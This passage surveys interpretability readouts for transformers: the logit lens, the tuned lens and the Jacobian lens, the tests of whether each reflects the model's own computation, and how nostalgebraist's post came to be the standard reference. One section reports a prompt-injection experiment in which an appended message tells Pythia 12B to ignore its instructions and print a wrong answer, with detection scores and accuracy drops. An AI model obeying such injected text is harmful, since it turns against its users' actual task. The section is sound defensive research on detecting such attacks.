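The model's final output ranks "dog" first half the time, but the regression reading gives "dog" a probability of only 0.08 because the long state (6, 0) dominates the average. Over the two cases, the KL divergence averages 0.78 nats for the regression reading and 0.38 for the reading trained with the KL loss. Normalisation before the unembedding would change these numbers, but regression would still average states, while the KL loss would average probabilities.

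Regression also fits parts of the state that have no effect on the output. This doesn't directly harm the decoded predictions, because each coordinate of the target has its own row of the matrix and the rows are fitted independently. But it makes $r^2$ an unreliable guide to the quality of those predictions, since a map could score well by reproducing many coordinates that have no effect on the head's output.

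A regression map is fitted to produce something like a real hidden state, which the next block can process, and this makes the mixed schemes possible. The tuned lens can produce any vector that leads to the right probabilities, even one very unlike a real hidden state, so its output is meant only for the output head. Regression is also quicker to fit, since it has a direct solution and doesn't need many training steps.

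### How much the constant, the matrix and the loss contribute

The tuned lens adds a matrix and a constant to the logit lens, and it is trained with a different loss from earlier learned readouts. Belrose and colleagues justify each of these three choices separately, but their perplexity results compare only the complete tuned lens with the logit lens, so they don't show how much each choice contributes.

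Yom Din and colleagues' maps have no constant and don't use the KL loss, yet they improve greatly on direct decoding in GPT-2, so a matrix fitted by regression is enough for a large gain. It is unclear what the KL loss adds, because the two papers use different measures. Yom Din and colleagues use precision@k and surprisal, which depend only on a reading's top token, so a reading with the right top token gets the best possible score even if it is far too confident. The tuned lens paper uses perplexity and bias, which also depend on the probabilities of other tokens.

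The role of the constant is harder to determine. Belrose and colleagues point out in another context that a probe can use a direction in which the hidden states always have a large positive value as an implicit constant. A regression map can do the same, so the success of a map without an explicit constant doesn't show that the correction for bias is unimportant. A proper test would fit a constant alone, a matrix alone and both together on the same model, under each of the two losses.

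### Early exit without retraining

Belrose and colleagues see their method as a form of early exit, and say that other early-exit procedures require modified training. This is true of BranchyNet and the 2019 translation models, but DeeBERT (which their paper cites), FastBERT and one version of Kaya and colleagues' networks added early classifiers to frozen models.

Like the tuned lens, Geva and colleagues' 2022 stopping rule worked on an ordinary next-token model without changing its weights. DeeBERT and FastBERT, by contrast, needed fine-tuning for a task.

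Yom Din and colleagues also applied their maps to early exit. Earlier systems of this kind had passed the intermediate state to the output head unchanged. Applying a learned map first let the model stop sooner, saving a further 7.9% of the layers in GPT-2 and 5.4% in BERT at a target of 95% accuracy.

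## Tests of whether the tuned lens shows the model's own computation, 2023 to 2026

A translator has millions of trained weights, so it could predict the model's output from features that merely accompany the ones the model uses. That would be good enough for early exit, which only needs the right answer, but not for finding out how the model works. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing hidden states and comparing the effect on the tuned lens with the effect on the model.

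### Erasing the directions the lens relies on

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) treats a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states, given by a unit vector $v$. If the lens shows the model's own computation, erasing a direction that strongly affects the lens's output should also strongly affect the model's output. The paper introduces causal basis extraction to find the directions that most affect the lens's output.

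1. Erase a direction by setting every state's value along it to the average. If $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, the altered state is
$$r(h, v) = h + \big((\bar{h} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

2. Measure how much this changes the lens's reading $f(h)$, averaged over many states. This is the direction's influence:
$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each search uses the same 131,072 tokens. Because a search can miss the best direction, sort the results by influence at the end.

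4. Erase each of these directions in the model itself, at every position of a text at once. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the final prediction moves.

Suppose the states at some layer of the three-token model average (0, 0), and one of them is (1, 0.5). Erasing the first coordinate gives (0, 0.5) and changes the reading by 0.20 nats. Erasing the second gives (1, 0) and changes it by 0.04 nats, so the first coordinate affects the reading more for this state.

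Belrose and colleagues set a direction to its average instead of zero because a lens may use the direction as an implicit constant. Zeroing such a direction would badly disturb the lens's output even though the direction carries no information about any particular text, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that later layers also use a hidden state to predict words at later positions, while the lens uses it only for the prediction at that state's own position.

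This is good evidence that the lens does not rely on accidental features, but a correlation of 0.89 is hard to judge without a comparison. Directions along which the states vary widely tend to affect both the lens and the model, and directions along which they hardly vary have little effect on either, so even a mediocre lens would show some correlation. The same measurement for the logit lens, or for a lens with a random matrix, would show how much.

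*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that erasure can leave behind some of the information it is meant to remove, or damage other concepts. Even if the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### Whether the lens and the model change in the same way

Because two outputs can change by the same amount in opposite directions, Belrose and colleagues ran a second test, which they call stimulus-response alignment. If a change to the hidden state makes the lens double the probability of "dog", the model's final probability for "dog" should rise too.

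The test replaces a state's values along the ten most influential directions at a layer with values from a different, randomly chosen text. This keeps the values within the range that the model normally produces. The stimulus is the change in the lens's reading, and the response is the change in the model's output.

Let $a_i$ be the change in token $i$'s log-probability in the lens and $b_i$ the change in the model. Belrose and colleagues compare the two using Aitchison geometry, a way of treating probability distributions as vectors. Their measure works out as a weighted correlation:

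$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i (a_i-\bar{a})(b_i-\bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (b_i-\bar{b})^2}}$$

The weights $w_i$ are the model's final probabilities before the change, so tokens with low probability count for little, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are weighted averages. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "the", and the lens's output changes by (1, 0, −1) while the model's changes by (1, −1, 0). Both changes favour "cat", but the largest drop is for "the" in the lens and for "dog" in the model. The similarity is then about 0.65.

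In Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because each lens had its own ten directions. The test also measures agreement with changes in the final output, so a lens that anticipates that output has an advantage whether or not the model has reached it by that layer.

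### Applications and their baselines

The tuned lens also made it possible to repeat an earlier experiment on more models. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used the logit lens on prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. Predictions decoded from early layers were often less affected by the wrong examples than the final layer's predictions, much as Kaya and colleagues' early classifiers had been less affected by a backdoor. The logit lens works too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo to repeat the experiment on them, but Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens and found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. On one reasoning task, accuracy after wrong examples peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

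Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to a prompt to override its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the tuned lens's log-probability for each possible answer at each layer and fed these values to two standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts.

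The baseline was a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average normal state, relative to how much normal states vary in that direction. It needs only the hidden states at the middle layer. The table gives the AUROC (1 is perfect separation) of the better of the two detectors for each lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline | Model's accuracy, normal → injected (%) |
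|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8 → 31.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5 → 24.7 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1 → 0.0 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 40 → 6 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3 → 0.0 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3 → 0.0 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7 → 6.5 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5 → 62.6 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9 → 49.1 |

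The tuned lens detects attacks perfectly or nearly so on five tasks, and is usually better than the logit lens. But it beats the distance baseline only on ARC-Challenge, ties with it on six tasks and loses on two. The baseline doesn't decode anything into words, so attack detection is no reason to prefer a lens. The test used one fixed attack message, and other attacks may be harder to detect. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the lens method follows a few numbers through all the layers while the baseline uses thousands from a single layer.

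The third application was to measure how difficult a question is for the model. They define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. If depth reflects difficulty, answers that settle late in the network should also settle late in training. To check this, they took 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B from different points in its training and found when the model's answer to each question stopped changing.

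With the tuned lens, the correlation between the two was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight tasks, and the logit lens gave a higher one on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande. The largest gap was on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, with 0.585 for the tuned lens and −0.340 for the logit lens.

Neither measure requires the answer to be right, and on some tasks the final model was hardly better than guessing (e.g. 21.4% on LogiQA). Both measures may partly reflect confidence, since an answer with a large lead over the other options will tend to stay ahead despite small changes from later layers and further training. Even so, the readings must contain some real information about the individual question, because the lens's training did not involve the earlier versions of the model.

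### How a good prediction can hide the steps before it

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final output, so its training does not reward showing the steps that lead there. This objection mattered in practice to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), whose *Do Llamas Work in English?* tested whether Llama 2, trained mostly on English text, passes through English when it answers in another language. When the model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, direct decoding gives "flower" at middle layers and the Chinese word at the end.

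"Do Llamas Work in English?" (Wendler et al., 2024) used the logit lens because a tuned lens learns to map every layer to the final prediction, which in this case is a Chinese word. The tuned lens could turn a state that encodes "flower" into that Chinese word. The more closely it matched the final prediction, the less it would show of the English stage that the study was meant to detect.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared the lenses directly on this point in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly using the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers by depth, from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top. One question has the answer "red", which the model reaches by first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned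 lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. "Mars" did appear lower in the tuned lens's ranking at some layers, but the expected answer ranked first.

A lens like this could still pass both of Belrose and colleagues' tests. For example, the hidden state might contain a "Mars" direction that later layers use to look up the planet's colour. A translator that turns "Mars" into "red" would depend on the same direction. Erasing it would remove "red" from both the lens's reading and the model's output, so its influence on the two would match, and both would change in the same way. The tests can therefore show that the lens draws on information the model uses, but not whether the model has already turned that information into an answer.

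### A lens built from derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different map, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of a final hidden state when one coordinate of an earlier state changes very slightly. For layer $l$ they compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over positions $t$, over $t$ itself and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The reading then uses the model's own head as usual:

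$$q_l = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The four ways of decoding with a frozen head differ as follows:

| Readout | Map before the head | What determines the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Nothing |
| Yom Din and colleagues' maps | A matrix | The final hidden state |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant | The model's final probabilities |
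| Jacobian lens | A matrix | The average effect of small changes to the state on present and later final states |

Fitting and differentiating can give different readings when two things tend to occur together. Suppose that in the three-token model, without normalisation, texts that produce the state (1, 0) always contain another word from which a later layer copies (0, 2). The final state is then (1, 2), and the model gives "dog" a probability of about 0.73. A fitted translator learns to map (1, 0) to (1, 2) and also reads "dog". But a small change to the earlier state doesn't affect what the model copies, so the final state changes by the same amount. $J_l$ is therefore the identity, and the lens that uses it reads "cat" with a probability of about 0.67.

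"Dog" is the better prediction of the output, while "cat" better describes what the state itself contributes. The Jacobian can also correct for representational drift. If later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, the Jacobian includes that rotation, and the lens applies it.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) makes a similar argument. Anthropic commissioned the review and gave its author an advance draft. According to the review, a regression predicts what the model will represent at the final layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative stays closer to the state's present contents, the review argues, because a very small change gives those layers little chance to do anything new. The review describes the tuned lens as a regression between hidden states, which fits Yom Din and colleagues' maps better, but the argument applies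 to both methods.

The average derivative is a crude summary, however, because a direction's effects can cancel if it raises a word's score in some texts and lowers it in others. The Jacobian lens also leaves out the constant in an ordinary linear approximation. Around a typical state $h_0$, that approximation would be $g(h_0) + J(h - h_0)$, where $g$ stands for the later layers, but the lens keeps only $Jh$. Anything that all the states share therefore stays in the reading, as it does in the logit lens.

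### Three lenses on steps known in advance

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model should compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the answer. They counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k into one score.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for questions with several steps and for associations, and larger for poetry, spelling errors, translation and the order of arithmetic operations. The tuned lens came last overall. It recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry, where the tested positions were full stops and line breaks. The next token there has little to do with the concept, so a lens can predict that token without showing the concept.

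The test uses concepts that differ from the output, so it counts against any lens that tracks the output closely, which is fair if the goal is to find hidden steps. The ranking reversed when the lenses were compared on agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was further from the final prediction than even the logit lens for most of the network.

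Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state, and they erased the direction for the intermediate concept. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses.

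They also swapped one concept for another. They measured how much of each concept's direction, $v_s$ and $v_t$, the hidden state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything orthogonal to both directions unchanged. The answer should then change to fit the new concept, and it did so considerably more often with the Jacobian lens's directions in all three sizes of Claude they tested. This is stronger evidence than the recovery scores because it depends on what the model does, not just on which words appear in a list.

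Gurnee and colleagues also compared the part of a concept that the lens can decode with the rest. They took the model's average state for a concept, such as a sport, and approximated it as closely as they could with 16 of the lens's token directions. This part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an example from a category and name it, then replaced one part of that example's vector with the same part of another's. Swapping the small part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. The lens's directions clearly matter for what the model can report, even though most of each state lies outside them.

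The comparison also helps explain what the tuned lens's constant does, which the 2023 papers left unclear. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity there, and without its constant the lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens predicted better at these layers only because of the constant, and that its predictions in effect did not depend on the input.

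That may not be true of every tuned lens. Translators start as the identity, so a matrix still close to the identity could be undertrained. Yom Din and colleagues' maps had no explicit constant term, yet they had greatly improved on direct decoding in the early layers of GPT-2.

Gurnee and colleagues say the tuned lens has given them no useful signal beyond the other two lenses, but that the logit lens is very useful in practice. The developers of the Jacobian lens ran all these tests on their own company's models, so attempts to repeat them elsewhere matter more.

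### Attempts on GPT-2 and Qwen

A newcomer to the field tried the Jacobian lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models, in the failed replication mentioned earlier for its filler tokens. The code passed two checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when $J_l$ was the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurements of the network. But the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own top prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the smallest model and at 22 of 23 layers of the next one. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens gave it a rank of 220 and the logit lens gave it 221.

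Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. In this test, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five places further on, which is more of a problem for them because its average includes effects on later positions. On the smallest model, its log-probabilities for those tokens were 8 to 9 nats lower. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

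Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, from 8,320 to 408, though it still did worse at every layer. States at the first positions are often unusually large, which probably distorts the average derivative. The logit lens also works better on GPT-2 than on most models, so there was less to correct. The test shows that the Jacobian lens isn't automatically a better readout, but it provides little evidence about the main claim because it didn't look for hidden intermediate steps.

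The review's author and two collaborators ran a closer replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with 25 texts. The results were mixed:

- The translation prompts worked, both for reading concepts and for swapping them, and so did the spelling errors.
- The scores for associations looked poor. The reviewer still counts this as a success, because the new test accepted only one word per prompt and related words ranked high.
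- Poetry and arithmetic failed. The reviewer suggests that the model may be too weak for these tasks or that the team made a mistake.
- In the questions with several steps, swapping the final answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept's.

The last result matters because overlap between token directions can be enough for a swap to change a model's answer. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first find "France" and then "Paris". But if the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" for another country also partly swaps the capital, so the answer could change even if the model never used "France" as a step. If overlap explains the change, swapping the capital directly should work at least as well, as it did in Qwen. In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate step worked better at the middle layers,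 which is hard to explain by overlap. The reviewer thinks the questions for Qwen were too easy.

A similar doubt applies when a lens gives English tokens for text in other languages. English tokens may have longer vectors in the unembedding, which would raise them in any ranking, and a word and its translation probably have similar directions. This doubt also applies to Wendler and colleagues' readings, because the logit lens uses the same output vectors. The reviewer still thinks the evidence as a whole favours English as the default form in these models.

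The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results in directions that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can partly decode, and that the Jacobian lens decodes them better. But the reviewer attributes most of this advantage to the inclusion of later positions. "Basketball", for instance, is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan" but quite a likely word later in the sentence. In the recovery tests, versions of the Jacobian lens that measured only the effect on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens. If the reviewer is right, correcting for drift between layers accounts for only a small part of the gain.

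According to the review, the Jacobian lens will probably be useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and will produce many false positives. The lens can also only output single tokens, so a concept such as "photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot".

### Readable middle layers in specially built models

Tests of this kind are easier when researchers know which intermediate results the task requires. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small looped transformers, which apply the same three blocks repeatedly. One task was to follow a chain of relations from item to item and name the last one. Training scored only the final answer.

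In one of the models, the logit lens recovered the correct intermediate item at the answer position after every pass, even on inputs longer than any in training. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state at that position with one from another example. On the next pass, the model applied the next relation from the original example to the other example's item. This showed that the model was using the decoded item, which a lens alone can't establish.

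This model has an advantage over ordinary transformers. Its number of passes matches the length of the input, so its head had to decode states after many different numbers of passes during training. Its states are readable partly because of this training, as in early-exit models. Liang and colleagues also found that looped models can reach correct answers through shortcuts, without representing every step. A lens that doesn't show an expected step may therefore be right, but Gurnee and colleagues' recovery scores would count this as a failure.

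A tuned lens seems to have helped with another specially built model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes a transformer whose units act like logical operations, such as "A and B" or "A and not B". Using the plain unembedding to decode what these units write in the middle of the network gives nothing readable. A tuned lens for each layer showed the abstract computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did. Only about half of the feed-forward units' inputs decoded to a recognisable category of words, even though most responded to specific features of the text.

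The tuned lens could show information at earlier layers than the logit lens because it corrects a rotated encoding, or because it predicts what the model has yet to compute. If the tuned lens shows the topic of a coming word at layer 10 and the logit lens shows it only at layer 14, the model may have represented the topic at layer 10 in another form, or the translator may have derived it from other information there. Swapping the topic's direction at layer 10, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their concepts, would help distinguish these possibilities.

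## How the forum post became the standard reference

In 2026 researchers still compare new lenses with the logit lens, and they usually trace the method to nostalgebraist's post. *The logit lens*, a chapter of an online course, credits nostalgebraist with coining the term in 2020 and says the idea "opened a whole strand of interpretability". The name comes from the post, but the procedure is older. Kao and colleagues applied BERT's output head to all its layers in January 2020, and Jastrzębski and colleagues applied an image network's classifier to its earlier blocks in 2017.

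### "Not seen made elsewhere"

Nostalgebraist opens *interpreting GPT* with an observation about GPT-2 "which I have not seen made elsewhere". There is no reason to doubt this, but it describes only what one person had read by August 2020. Nostalgebraist didn't claim to be first or to have searched the literature. The post contains little about earlier research. In it, nostalgebraist remarks that other work on the inside of transformers had mostly studied attention, and compares GPT-2's gradual refinement to an earlier design, Universal Transformers, but doesn't mention probes or early exit.

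Readers of *interpreting GPT* pointed to related work, including *Looking for Grammar in All The Right Places*, for its similar pictures of a model's layers, and Voita and colleagues' results on masked language models. Later, a reader came across Kao and colleagues' paper, which they said "invents essentially the same technique as the logit lens", and asked people who cite the post to consider citing the paper as well. This comment probably dates from 2024 or later, because an older copy of the thread lacks it but already has a complaint about a software change from around March 2024.

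The reader is right about the procedure, although the two studies found different things. The correction is also incomplete, since nobody in the thread mentions Jastrzębski and colleagues or Xu and colleagues' translation probe. Nostalgebraist has updated the post twice, to add the measurements against the input and to link to the second notebook, but hasn't added a reference to Kao and colleagues. The first sentence is still true of August 2020, but someone who skips the comments could easily read it as a claim to priority.

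### A slow start, then steady use

The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about risks from AI publish long essays. The forum keeps a dated list of later posts that link to *interpreting GPT*. Leaving out comments and one duplicate, the numbers are:

| Year | Later posts that link to *interpreting GPT* |
|---|---|
| 2020 (from September) | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 10 |
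| 2023 | 16 |
| 2024 | 13 |
| 2025 | 13 |
| 2026 (to July) | 8 |

The post had little visible influence on the forum for its first 16 months. From 2022 onwards, writers linked to it about once a month, in posts on subjects as varied as a Go-playing program, lying in language models and sparse autoencoders. A link doesn't show that the writer used the method, and the increase in links may only reflect a growing number of forum posts about language models. But probably few forum posts still attract links at this rate after six years.

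The accompanying notebook let readers try the method, and nostalgebraist often sent them to it. When Gurkenglas asked how the layers compared with the input, nostalgebraist first answered with the notebook setting that would plot the comparison. Another reader asked how an instruction to end a sentence with a particular word would affect the earlier words, and nostalgebraist encouraged them to test it in the notebook. More than three years after the post, someone complained in the thread about the notebook, which an update to Hugging Face's model library had affected, so at least one person was probably still trying to run it.

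Academic researchers took up the method over the same period. Langedijk and colleagues list several examples in their DecoderLens paper. Merullo and colleagues used the logit lens in 2023 to identify stages in how GPT models answer questions, and Halawi and colleagues used it to find the layers where a prediction suddenly becomes wrong.

Langedijk and colleagues say the logit lens directly inspired their own method. They wanted to study models with a separate encoder and decoder. The logit lens works only on the decoder of such models, because no residual stream connects the two parts. They therefore stopped the encoder at an intermediate layer, normalised its output as usual and ran the whole decoder on it to generate an answer. They tested Flan-T5, a question-answering model from Google with 24 encoder layers, on a question about the capital of Colombia. Given the output of layer 8, the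 decoder repeated the question. With layer 12 it produced the correct answer in a full sentence, with layer 16 a statement that Colombians are very friendly, and with layer 19 "Buenos Aires". The top layer gave "bogota".

Across 193 countries and three sizes of the model, some intermediate layer answered more of the capitalised questions correctly than the top layer. With lowercase questions, the top layer was always best. Langedijk and colleagues suspect this is because lowercase country names more often split into several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can look up the capital city.

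A whole decoder can contribute far more to a reading than a single output matrix. In another experiment, Langedijk and colleagues trained a small model to find values that make a logical formula true. Its decoder still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order when they fed it random noise. About 29% of correctly formatted answers are right by chance, and the readings from the embeddings and the first two encoder layers were right no more often. A well-formed answer from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has started to solve the problem.

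There seem to be no reliable figures for how often academic papers cite the post. The reader who found Kao and colleagues' paper guessed that the post was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked for statistics, but nobody in the thread supplied any. Without comparable counts for the post and the papers by Kao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, we can't say how large the gap in citations is.

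### Two communities that read different things

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of researchers who studied language models in similar ways but published in different places. The older group came from natural language processing. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of how neural networks represent grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

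The newer group calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish research at OpenAI on image networks from methods that only highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. Some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021. The community that grew around them included many people from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, who hoped that understanding models would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

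Until mid-2023, members of the newer group shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, in turn, often began their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022, so their readers could easily miss earlier work.

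NLP researchers complained about this on social media. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state to see how the output changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

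The forum only partly explains the separation. Saphra had earlier examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Work on language therefore had a small audience even within academic machine learning when Kao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues wrote their papers.

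This account explains only part of the logit lens's history. It fits where the post appeared and nostalgebraist's remark that earlier work had mostly studied attention. NLP researchers had studied attention closely, but they had also published a great deal on probes, individual neurons and the geometry of hidden states. But the post came out before the mechanistic researchers turned to language models, and none of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote mentions the logit lens.

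Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist, along with two later papers, and don't mention Kao and colleagues or Xu and colleagues in their main text. They bring up the lens only in passing, as an example of a probe whose design reflects the model's own processing. Still, both know the NLP literature well, and they were writing about overlooked precedents. If they didn't think of the Kao and Xu papers either, those papers were probably not well known in NLP as forerunners of the lens, so different reading habits can't fully explain why forum readers missed them.

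Langedijk and colleagues' paper is further evidence of this. Its related-work section cites two papers for earlier projections into vocabulary space, but neither is an early version of the lens, and the section doesn't mention Kao and colleagues or Xu and colleagues. The omission of Xu and colleagues is more surprising, since they had also decoded the intermediate encoder layers of a translation model.

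The two groups have since moved closer together. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic. Mechanistic researchers publish more often at general machine learning conferences, though Nanda conceded at the panel that they still rarely submit to specialised NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that ACL's preprint policy used to discourage them from submitting there but no longer does.

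### Rediscovery and failure to cite

Nostalgebraist almost certainly arrived at the method independently. Much of the post is about why the input becomes unreadable after GPT-2's first layer. Anyone who knew Kao and colleagues' paper would have had an obvious comparison to make, since they had found that the input stays readable through most of BERT. Rediscovering a published method isn't a fault in a forum post that only reports what its author has seen.

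Researchers writing later academic papers have more of a duty to look for precedents. But until the comment appeared, nothing in the thread pointed readers to Kao and colleagues, and anyone who learned the method from the post is right to credit it as their source. Citing the post alone is misleading when the writer presents it as the first use of the procedure, and citing Kao and colleagues as well would largely fix that.

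The omission matters more when a paper compares its method with everything that came before. Belrose and colleagues set aside other early-exit procedures because those require changes to training. That reason doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues' probe, which worked on an ordinary frozen model, yet the main text doesn't cite it. There is no sign that Belrose and colleagues knew about the probe, but readers missed a useful comparison with a very similar design.

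One could reply to the complaints about rediscovery that the newer research used old methods to ask new questions about models that generate text. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree, saying that work on induction heads (pairs of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern) went beyond earlier descriptions of single heads. But they think the goals and methods of mechanistic research on language models directly continued those of the existing field.

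The reply works well for Kao and colleagues' paper, since the words they decoded were already in BERT's input. It works less well for Xu and colleagues, who had also followed the next word through the layers of a text-generating model. However, they used a trained probe and looked for the correct word instead of the word the model predicted.

### Why the post and not the papers

The best-supported explanation for the post's success is that it was already on LessWrong when its audience grew. The post included the name, the plots and the first notebook in August 2020, but only three later forum posts linked to it before 2022. Meanwhile, GPT-3 and its successors drew many new researchers to language models, and a large share of those interested in how the models work read LessWrong. The timing alone would have helped Kao and colleagues just as much, so being on LessWrong probably mattered too.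 However, the evidence is only a rough match in dates, and the link counts come from the same forum that published the post.

The choice of GPT-2 over BERT probably also helped. The newcomers mostly wanted to understand models that generate text. GPT-2's output head also lacks BERT's extra layer, so later methods that split a prediction into contributions from each part of the model work much better on GPT-2. This evidence is indirect because it shows why GPT-2 was more useful to these researchers, but not what led them to the post.

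The name has caught on, because the tuned lens, the DecoderLens and the Jacobian lens all borrow from it. A 2026 forum post, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, uses both the old name and the new one. This doesn't show that the name made the method popular, since people also adopt the names of methods they already find useful. But Kao and colleagues did make their finding harder to look up. Their paper has circulated under two titles. *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers* doesn't mention reading hidden layers, and *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* describes the finding but doesn't name the method.

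There is direct evidence that people used the notebook, but not that it brought the method more users than it would otherwise have had. The plots may also have attracted users, but this is conjecture. Readers studied them closely enough to find a problem with the KL measurements, but nobody in the thread gives them as a reason for using the method. Citations of the post plausibly led to more citations, though this is also conjecture. A researcher who learns about the logit lens from a paper that cites only nostalgebraist will probably cite only nostalgebraist too, and may never open the thread where a reader mentions Kao and colleagues.
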